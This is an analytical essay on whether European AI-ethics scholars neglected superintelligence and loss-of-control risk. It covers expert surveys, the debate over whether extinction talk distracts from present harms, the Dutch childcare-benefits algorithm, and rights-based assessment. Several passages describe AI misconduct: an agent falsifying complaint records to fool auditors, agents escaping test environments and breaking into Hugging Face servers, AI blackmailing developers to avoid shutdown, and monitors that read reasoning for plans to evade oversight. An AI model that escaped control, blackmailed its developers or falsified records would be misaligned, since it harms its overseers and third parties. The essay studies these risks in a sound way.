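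Problems that are hard in general can often be solved in particular cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers solved an instance with 85,900 points exactly. Language models already predict people's next words far better than chance, which counts against applying the theorem directly to human data. Its defenders can answer that words are a small part of behaviour and that the models would have to maintain their margin over chance as situations grow more complex. Even then, the theorem would concern human-like cognition, and a system could be hard to switch off without resembling a person.

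### What progress in 2025 and 2026 can settle

Bentley's claim that each new kind of problem needs a new algorithm has held up worst. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, and in July 2025 general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. METR, an American group that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 put the programming tasks that AI agents could complete reliably at about half an hour of human work, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and later models have gone further. None of this is superintelligence, so Bentley's prediction of "never" still stands. Van Rooij's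 theorem is about how difficulty grows without limit, so no finite run of tests could refute it. Benchmarks also can't show whether a machine understands anything, because they only measure what it does, so Floridi can accept every result and keep his thesis about understanding. But his inference from that thesis to safety gets harder to defend as machines do a wider range of things without understanding.

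### Is a low probability reason enough?

If the sceptics were right that superintelligence was very unlikely, a single researcher could reasonably leave it alone, since nobody can study everything, but a whole field, or a public body that advises on risk, would need a better reason. The HLEG weighed a small chance against very great harm in its draft, as Häggström had at the 2017 workshop. The decision to study such a risk also depends on whether research could make the harm less likely, and on how long that research would take.

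European engineers already work this way in some fields. Aviation rules require makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, around one in a billion per flight hour. But the makers can estimate such figures from known failure rates. If invented probabilities were accepted for superintelligence, anyone could justify a research budget by imagining a large enough disaster. Floridi's complaint about the word "could" is fair to the extent that a risk needs some support beyond being conceivable.

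Häggström thought that giving an AI system acceptable goals might take decades of research, so the work had to start long before superintelligence was close. For illustration, if the work took 30 years, and superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years and a 20 per cent chance within 40, waiting ten years to start would double the chance of finishing too late, from 10 to 20 per cent. A sceptic could reply that early work may be useless, since researchers in 2017 didn't know what kind of system they would have to control. That is a better reason for waiting than low probability, but it would have applied even if superintelligence had seemed likely.

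Pinker argued for silence on different grounds. He said that people already worry about nuclear war and the climate, and that another global threat might make them give up on the future. Häggström answered that this argument is unnecessary if the threat isn't real, and that ignoring a real threat could get everyone killed. When nobody knows whether the threat is real, he thought, the sensible course is to discuss it openly and try to find out.

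### What experts expected

The best-known early survey of expert opinion on the likelihood of superintelligence was largely European. Vincent Müller, a German philosopher then teaching in Thessaloniki, and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2014. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely it was that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe.

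| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
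| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The Greek group is the closest to a sample of ordinary European AI researchers. Its members expected high-level machine intelligence at about the same time as the most-cited researchers did. They were less worried about a catastrophe, but the 6 per cent chance they gave it isn't negligible. Across all the groups, only about 4 per cent of respondents said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent.

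These answers are now old, and they were weak evidence even at the time. Only one in ten of the Greek members replied, and people who found the questions silly probably ignored them. Almost half of all replies came from participants at AGI conferences, who had chosen the subject. Häggström cited the median of 2050 as the view of the hundred most-cited researchers, but 71 of them hadn't answered.

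Bentley distrusted such surveys altogether. In one from 2017, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Bentley compared this with a 1961 forecast by Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, who expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Shannon was clearly wrong. But if experts are bad at forecasting AI, confident forecasts that something will never happen are also doubtful.

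Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American society, surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them in Europe, for a 2025 report. Some 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

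It remains unclear whether Europeans were more sceptical than others. Expectations can vary widely by region. In the 2017 survey, Asian researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. But neither that contrast nor 26 replies from Greece show what European trustworthy-AI scholars thought. On this evidence, disbelief was a respectable position but not the consensus among AI researchers.

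### Who gains from the claim?

The hype objection would stand even if superintelligence were possible, because it concerns who profits when people believe in superintelligence. Westerstrand and colleagues develop the objection using the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, someone who argues in good faith claims that her statement is true, that she means it, and that it respects the norms she shares with her listeners. If any of these claims fails, listeners may suspect that she is acting strategically rather than trying to reach an understanding.

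The Finnish scholars particularly doubt the sincerity of some who warn of existential risk. Sam Altman gave such warnings while running OpenAI, whose mission is to build AGI. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AGI company of his own. A technology that seems powerful enough to end humanity also looks like a good investment. OpenAI publicly called for regulation but lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act. Westerstrand and colleagues also suspect the British government of mixed motives, since it warned of extinction while aiming to become an "AI superpower". They also object that such warnings draw attention and money away from present harms.

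They concede that some people who warn of extinction believe what they say, and that motives are hard to establish from outside. A speaker's interests also matter a great deal when her word is the only evidence, but very little when listeners can check her argument. Häggström and Metzinger had no AGI company to promote. Companies can also gain from the claim that catastrophic risks are fanciful, because a regulator who believes it will impose fewer rules.

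The idea's origins also drew suspicion. The British computer scientist Wilks (2019) argued in a London lecture that science fiction had helped to motivate the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. He may be right, but an idea can appear in fiction and still be plausible, as when Jules Verne wrote about people travelling to the Moon a century before anyone did.

The hype objection had more support in 2025, when the European Commission did rely on company heads' claims. In a budget speech that May, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". In November, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A Czech blog post, peberanek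 (2025), *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, reproduces the opening of their letter, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published. In that opening, the scientists explain that the Commission had disclosed its sources after a lengthy process. The sources were Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, whose claims the scientists call "marketing statements" in the letter.

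RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that the scientists asked von der Leyen to check the marketing claims of AI products carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence. They worried that repeating unverified claims would distort EU policymaking, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Their request was reasonable, since Amodei and Altman sell AI models, Huang sells the chips those models run on, and the Commission could have consulted researchers with less at stake. But the letter disputes a date and the evidence for it, and someone could sign it while believing that loss of control deserves study. "Approach human reasoning" is also so vague that nobody will be able to tell at the end of 2026 who was right.

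## Did they think present harms should come first?

Many did, but for different reasons. Some held that present harms are more urgent because they are certain (the urgency claim). Others held that attention and money are limited, so talk of extinction draws both away from present harms (the distraction claim). Still others held that work on present harms also reduces later ones, which leaves little need for separate work on loss of control (the overlap claim). A person can accept any of these claims and reject the rest. Before ChatGPT, the urgency claim was a good reason for an individual researcher to work on present harms. The evidence for the distraction claim is weak, and the overlap claim is only partly true.

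For claims this popular, few explicit statements by European scholars date from before 2023. The Commission wanted to work on current problems, and the Finnish critics of extinction warnings made the distraction claim in 2024. Two of the most quoted early versions are American. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the researcher Kate Crawford called such worries a distraction in 2016. The view that these claims guided what Europeans studied is therefore partly an inference.

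### Certain and therefore urgent?

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), then at Oxford and Cambridge, tried to separate the reasons people put "near-term" issues first. Some feel a special duty to people alive today, or to the worst off. Others think advanced AI is far away, or doubt that anyone can do useful work on it yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone also noticed that the label mixes up how advanced a system is, how soon its effects arrive, and how certain and extreme those effects are. These don't always go together. A simple algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations, and a researcher who divides the field into "now" and "superintelligence" may overlook it.

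The most persuasive argument for putting present harms first is that researchers can learn more about them. Someone who studies a present harm can find the people it affects, try a remedy and see whether it works. If two harms are equally bad and one is already happening, it makes sense to start with that one.

But a harm can be certain without being the most urgent, because urgency depends on the cost of waiting. For a present harm, a year's delay costs a year of damage, h. For a future catastrophe of size H, it costs Δp × H, where Δp is how much the delay raises the chance that a remedy comes too late. Present harms are more urgent when

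h > Δp × H.

If the future harm is 1,000 times as large as the present harm, the future risk is more urgent when a year's delay raises the chance of being too late by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody in 2018 could estimate that increase, so nobody could show whether the urgency claim was true in this sense. Many European lawyers would also refuse to add up people's rights in this way.

The claim that present harms should come first would be weaker if deployed systems began to evade correction, or if research on control turned out to be both useful and slow. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues, who are sceptical of extinction scenarios, proposed checkpoints that would serve as warning signs. One is a fully automated economy, which a hostile superintelligence would need before it could do without people. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against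 AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) object that several of these checkpoints would be reached only after a superintelligence exists, when people may no longer be able to intervene.

In Europe between 2018 and 2022, nearly all the evidence from deployed systems concerned present harms. The evidence for loss-of-control risk consisted of thought experiments and some odd laboratory results. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms. The EU's data protection regulation applied from May 2018, so lawyers also had rules to enforce.

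### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters, stopping their payments and demanding back everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from parents caught up in the affair. The broadcaster RTL exposed it in 2018. The government resigned in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

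An algorithm helped the officials choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Removing that input wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem, because a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode can act as a proxy for nationality.

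The number of payments is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. By January 2024, 68,376 people had applied for compensation, and the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, which entitled each to €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The authorities had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). But NL Times reported in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) that the newspaper NRC had found that at least 20,000 of the parents who received money were not victims. NL Times had earlier reported that the whole recovery operation was expected to cost €11.7 billion.

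It is also unclear how much of this harm AI caused. In its Dutch FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty described the model as a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. People made the rule that families had to repay everything after a small mistake, and a fairer model would have exposed different families to the same rule. Officials could also have switched the model off at any time, so nobody had lost control of it.

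The case still gave researchers questions they could answer, such as which inputs a fraud model uses, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and whether the people it flags can appeal. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* recounts how journalists and human-rights researchers asked the same questions about welfare systems in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia. In Denmark, Amnesty examined a model that used nationality to help find people who had moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the model were not fraud.

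That figure doesn't show discrimination, even though it sounds damning. If 1 per cent of recipients were cheating, a model would do ten times better than random selection if 10 per cent of the people it flagged were cheating. Amnesty's stronger objection was to the use of citizenship, whatever the success rate. A researcher can settle points like these with records and a legal test, and a finding may help someone within a year or two. In 2021, research on superintelligence offered neither a comparable way to settle questions nor the prospect of helping anyone so soon.

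### Does talk of extinction take attention away?

The claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from present problems predates the pause letter. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, participants suggested that stories about superintelligence, though important, may distract from pressing current issues. In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

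The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms makes most sense where time is limited, since a minister can read only so many briefings and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Companies might also welcome a debate about future machines because it delays rules for the products they sell now. Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The claim would be false if present harms received at least as much attention as they would have without the extinction talk.

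Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and can also explain the growing worry about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the height of the extinction debate, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. For this report, the main weakness of their analysis is that most of the examples are American.

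The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw headlines about immediate risks, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

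Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each type of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

| | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Study 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact −0.42 and likelihood +0.36, both on scales from 1 to 10 |
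| Study 3 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (1 to 5); impact +0.11 and likelihood +0.07 (1 to 10) |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. For immediate harms, only the rise in Study 1 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would look significant by chance alone.

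The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction claim. It just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall among those participants was probably small. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it wasn't an exact replication.

Across the groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. Extinction may attract less public concern than other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages for campaigners, also found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

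These experiments test a narrow version of the distraction claim. Participants read a handful of headlines, while a politician may hear about extinction for months. The experiments meas

public concern rather than research funding, and their main results rest on rating scales. A person can give everything a high score on such scales, whereas a funding panel that supports one project has to turn down another. The experiments took place in the US and Britain after the pause letter, so they can't show what occupied European scholars in 2019. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

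### Does work on present harms cover later ones?

Swoboda and colleagues call the most ambitious version of the overlap claim the Argument from Human Frailty. The argument is roughly that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design, reckless use or weak regulation, that society already has good reasons to correct those failings, and that it therefore has little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

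Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument is either doubtful or empty. It is doubtful because many researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that also counts as human failing, so does every technological disaster, and the advice to correct human failings gives no practical guidance. Finding out which failings matter most may itself require studying the extreme scenarios.

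The claim would be false if a system could pass every test developed for present harms and still resist correction. For example, if the complaints agent described earlier closed complaints without solving them, but equally often for every group of customers, a fairness audit would find no discrimination. An audit might expose the falsified records, but only if the agent wasn't capable enough to fool the auditor.

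A more modest version survives this objection. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worked at the two Cambridge centres, set it out in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in January 2019. They argued that the perceived separation between the camps was a mistake. In their view, people worried about the long term should care about current policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could shape later outcomes. People working on immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency plans. This doesn't imply that either kind of work can replace the other.

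A later paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A lawyer might want human oversight so that a parent can challenge a fraud score, and a safety researcher might want it so that someone can stop a system that misbehaves. Both could vote for the same rule, but they might later disagree about how strong the off switch needs to be.

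In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety to see how much the fields share in practice. Both fields work on auditing, governance, explaining what systems do, building sound benchmarks and learning human values, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers ask whether an explanation is useful to the person a decision affects, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system's behaviour.

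Some methods, such as autoencoders, serve both ethics and safety research. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from an internal code, so the code has to capture the input's main features. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias in how a system represents people, and safety researchers use them to find recognisable concepts inside a model. In principle, similar methods could reveal that a fraud model relies on nationality or that a language model has detected that it is being tested.

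The overlap doesn't extend to methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only in the safety papers. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor checks those steps for signs of a plan to cheat or avoid oversight. This would not have helped in the Dutch case, because that model produced a risk score and made no plans. Someone could adapt the method to look for prejudiced reasoning, but its main use is against systems that can work around their overseers. Even there it may fail, because the written steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

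The two fields have done little joint work on the problems they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the papers, putting 95.4 per cent in a category they call disengagement and finding only 59 that substantially joined the two fields' concerns. The researchers' own scores for 272 papers agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they had read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the exact count is uncertain. "Disengagement" is also a harsh word for a specialist paper that had no reason to mention the other field.

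The 59 bridging papers were mostly about values and governance. None dealt with making systems robust against errors and attacks, a subject to which Europe's certification engineers could have contributed a lot.

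## Did the fundamental-rights approach push these risks out of view?

The fundamental-rights approach made loss of control easy to leave out, but did not exclude it. An assessor who starts from rights looks for a system in use, a person it harms and someone who must remedy the harm. All three might be missing when a system escapes supervision. Yet European human-rights law also obliges states to protect people's lives from dangerous activities, and the HLEG's draft called for freedom from subordination to AI systems. Scholars could have extended the approach to loss of control, but few did before 2023.

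The claim that a focus on fundamental rights narrowed what European scholars studied is largely an inference. They often explained why they started from rights, but they rarely gave this focus as their reason for setting aside superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, came closest to giving that reason, but only in 2025.

### From Charter rights to questions about a system

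The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in December 2009. The HLEG started from it partly for practical reasons. According to Smuha, the choice helped 52 people from very different professions find common ground, and human rights seemed more likely than other moral frameworks to be accepted outside Europe. The group also had a precedent in the 1997 Oviedo Convention, which based rules for biology and medicine on human rights. That convention came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

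The method moves from the abstract to the concrete. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI illustrated it in the draft with human dignity. If people have value simply because they are human, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which gives the principle of autonomy. They can't choose freely without enough information, so autonomy requires informed consent. The group then turned its principles into requirements for developers, and the requirements into a list of questions.

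An assessor then asks such questions about one particular system. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) divides the work into three phases. The assessor first establishes what the system does and where, then identifies the rights at risk and estimates the impact on them, and finally chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm and tests whether they work. In doing so, the assessor asks whose right the system affects, who is responsible, how serious the effect is, and what remedy exists.

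Article 27 of the AI Act requires this kind of assessment. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Parliament had wanted it for nearly all high-risk systems, but Mantelero reports that the Commission and the member states pushed for a narrower scope.

### A credit score and a research agent

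Suppose a bank wants to use an AI system to score loan applicants. It tests the system on 5,000 women and 5,000 men who all repaid earlier loans. The system would have refused 400 of the women and 200 of the men.

Suppose also that a laboratory runs an AI agent that designs and carries out computer experiments with little supervision. The agent is meant to stay inside a closed test environment, but it writes its own software and might find a way out.

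| Question | Credit-scoring system | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose right? | Loan applicants, who have rights to non-discrimination and data protection | The owners and users of any computer it reaches; in the worst case, everyone alive |
| Who is responsible? | The bank, and the company that supplied the system | The laboratory, though after an escape it may be unable to act |
| How serious? | Twice as many wrong refusals among women as among men | Anything from a day's work for a technician to mass death, with no record of past cases to show how likely each is |
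| What remedy? | An explanation, a review by a person, a corrected decision, compensation | Compensation after a small break-in, none after an irreversible catastrophe |

The questions about seriousness and remedy remain largely unanswered for the agent. Unlike the bank, which can count its mistakes, the laboratory has no past escapes to count. Remedies also assume that the claimant is still alive and that the defendant can obey a court. A judge could order the laboratory to switch the agent off, but the order would achieve nothing if the laboratory had already tried and failed.

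A small escape is much easier to assess. In July 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left supposedly controlled environments and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. An assessor could name the victim and the company responsible and estimate the damage. The four questions are less useful for larger escapes that are harder to reverse, which worry people most.

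Mantelero also distinguishes rights assessment, which examines a specific, existing application, from "technology assessment", which considers where a whole technology may lead. No capable research agent existed in 2019, so a scholar who did only rights assessments could regard superintelligence as someone else's job without having any view on whether it was dangerous.

However, Mantelero also argues that a risk can become real long before it does any harm, once people can foresee what the risk is, whom and what it affects, and what might follow. His example is the atomic bomb, whose risk became real during the experiments to build it. He is interpreting Article 27, which doesn't cover bomb research or most AI laboratories, but his reasoning would also fit an AI agent in a test environment.

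Risks to fundamental rights are hard to assess even in ordinary AI systems. The EU's rights agency interviewed providers, users and experts for its report on high-risk AI, and found that many of those who develop, sell or use such systems don't know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically (FRA, 2025). Specialists who were still working out how to assess systems such as credit scoring had an understandable reason not to take up superintelligence as well.

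### Should large numbers outweigh one person's claim?

A deeper disagreement is about how to compare harms. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of a loss by its size and ranks risks by the result. Under a rights approach, some ways of treating a person are unjustified however large the total benefit. For example, if a fraud-detection system wrongly ruined 100 families and saved ten million taxpayers a few euros each, the savings might outweigh the losses in an expected-value calculation, but the families would still have a claim that the state must respect.

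The HLEG's final Guidelines include a strict version of this idea. Smuha explains that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may balance them against other goals. If developers cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not proceed with the system in that form.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue against expected-value reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in today's decisions. They argue that no harm to people alive now could outweigh a 1 per cent chance of an outcome that affects a practically unlimited number of future people, so a longtermist could dismiss human rights violations as unimportant by comparison.

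The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the number of people who would lose their lives or never get to live. If that number is 10¹⁵, an illustrative figure for everyone who might ever live, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe gives an expected loss of 10¹³ lives, more than 1,000 times the number of people alive today. The conclusion that the expected loss is very large hardly depends on the evidence, because even a one-in-a-million chance would give an expected loss of a billion lives.

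Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are unreliable. Anyone can estimate how often a coin lands on heads by tossing it many times, but surveys about AGI only collect personal judgments about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues also object that the calculation looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count over values that are not, such as dignity and justice.

Their paper's title contrasts accountability with "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions", but they accept that future people matter, that long-term risks deserve attention, and that forecasting methods can be useful. They argue that rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against threats to humanity. This path may be realistic, but they offer little evidence for calling it about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned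 AI. Their argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about rights, but it does not justify ignoring loss of control.

The best reply to AlgorithmWatch doesn't depend on future generations. Among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, about the population of Germany. Someone could reject longtermism completely and still think that a risk of this size deserved a great deal of research.

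A defender of rights who objects to adding up lives could still object to this risk, because each living person would face a 1 per cent chance of death and would have a complaint against whoever imposed it. European safety rules already limit the risk to each individual. Dutch planning rules for hazardous industry limit the risk of death at a given home to one in a million per year, however many people live nearby. A 1 per cent risk over 30 years is about one in 3,000 per year, more than 300 times that limit.

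A rights approach can be stricter than an expected-value calculation. Suppose a company believes that its system would prevent 200 million early deaths by curing diseases, but also has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If only living people count, the system would save more lives than it costs in expectation, because 1 per cent of the world's population is about 83 million people. Under a rights approach, it also matters whether the company may impose such a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. But no society can forbid every risk to life, because that would mean banning cars. A rights approach therefore needs a limit on acceptable risk, and nobody can apply that limit without some idea of how probable the harm is.

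This reply doesn't resolve AlgorithmWatch's complaint about unreliable probabilities, because the 1 per cent figure is an assumption. But an assessor can apply a limit without an exact figure if there are grounds for thinking that the risk is above or below the limit. In 2019 there was no agreed evidence for either conclusion about superintelligence. This lack of evidence was a good reason to refuse to rank superintelligence above every present harm, but it didn't justify leaving the risk unstudied.

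### The right to life and the precautionary principle

Article 2 of the Charter protects the right to life, and must do so at least as strongly as the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention requires states to refrain from killing and to take reasonable steps to protect people from others and from dangerous activities.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities violate the right to life if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures. The risk from superintelligence would not have met this demanding test in 2019, because few people thought it was immediate and it did not threaten any particular person.

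*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is a closer parallel. In 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and it required states to regulate in advance how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised. Training highly capable AI systems in a laboratory could count as such an activity. But inspectors had found a well-understood hazard, methane, at the Istanbul site, whereas AI experts disagreed about whether there was a hazard at all.

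Human-rights law can also deal with global harms that lie partly in the future. In April 2024 the same court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. That decision relied on decades of climate research. There was no comparable body of evidence for loss of control, so a court would probably have rejected a similar case about AI. But scholars don't have to decide whether a state has broken the law, so they can study a possible threat to life long before a court would recognise it.

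The precautionary principle is meant for this situation. It allows EU authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists have settled whether it exists. The principle appears in the treaties under environmental policy, and the courts also apply it to health. But in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court that upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed also said that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk and need some scientific evidence, even if it is incomplete.

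A sceptic could use the *Pfizer* judgment to argue against a ban on AGI research, since the evidence in 2019 was mostly theoretical, but it would be much harder to use the judgment to argue against studying the risk. In its 2000 guidance, the Commission expected authorities that took precautions to keep gathering evidence, and the HLEG asked for research in its draft for the same reason. The European Parliament had already applied the precautionary principle to this field. In a code of conduct annexed to its 2017 resolution on robotics, it told researchers to follow the principle and designers to build in "kill switches".

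### The same rights, different conclusions

The draft by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI contains language that could easily cover loss of control. In it, the group defined human autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". The group also wanted stricter testing for more autonomous systems, and assurance that they would keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser".

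But the group explained autonomy mainly through everyday cases, such as the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and the right to opt out. The final text, as *Respect for human autonomy* reproduces it, is slightly weaker. It says AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate" people, which implies that some subordination might be justified. The draft also lists five families of rights that suit the AI field especially well: dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights. It mentions physical integrity under dignity but doesn't name the right to life.

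In one footnote, the HLEG used its rights vocabulary to warn that artificial moral agents, which would act on their own moral judgments, could threaten human autonomy and self-determination. The footnote was in the section on long-term concerns, which the group later cut down, but it shows that members could connect such concerns with the principles they had derived from rights.

The group's disagreement over AGI is better evidence. The whole HLEG adopted the rights approach, a decision Smuha describes as an important step towards agreement. Yet its members remained divided over AGI, and she adds that they often didn't split along the lines between academics, industry and civil society. Since people on both sides had accepted the rights approach, it can't by itself explain why some of them wanted AGI left out. They disagreed about whether AGI was a realistic risk.

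By 2021, campaigners also had a policy tool suited to these risks, but they used it for others. *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), proposed a temporary ban on AI systems with severe impacts on "actual and potential human rights". The systems would then be reassessed and could be banned permanently. The word "potential" leaves room for a system that has not yet harmed anyone, but ECNL's example of a system that deserves a permanent ban is facial recognition, which police forces were already using.

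Many scholars learned the fundamental-rights approach on cases such as facial recognition and credit scoring, where it worked well, and carried on with similar cases. They probably never decided against extending it to superintelligence or loss of control. Keeping to familiar cases was still a choice about how to use the approach, since nothing in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights limits it to systems already in use.

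Rights bodies still differ in how they treat these risks. In Britain, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns of human extinction from AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that its members would find it hard to separate "mundane issues" such as privacy and algorithmic bias from existential risk. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights (2026) named four areas for action on AI: a funded role for civil society, access to data for independent researchers, money for oversight bodies, and investment in digital literacy and human-rights compliance. None explicitly covers loss of control, although better-funded oversight bodies might help with it.

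Six months later, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for urgent global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). Prothom Alo quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". His office described the danger in more familiar terms, listing risks that include disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, all of which a rights lawyer could assess without imagining superintelligence (Farge, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*).

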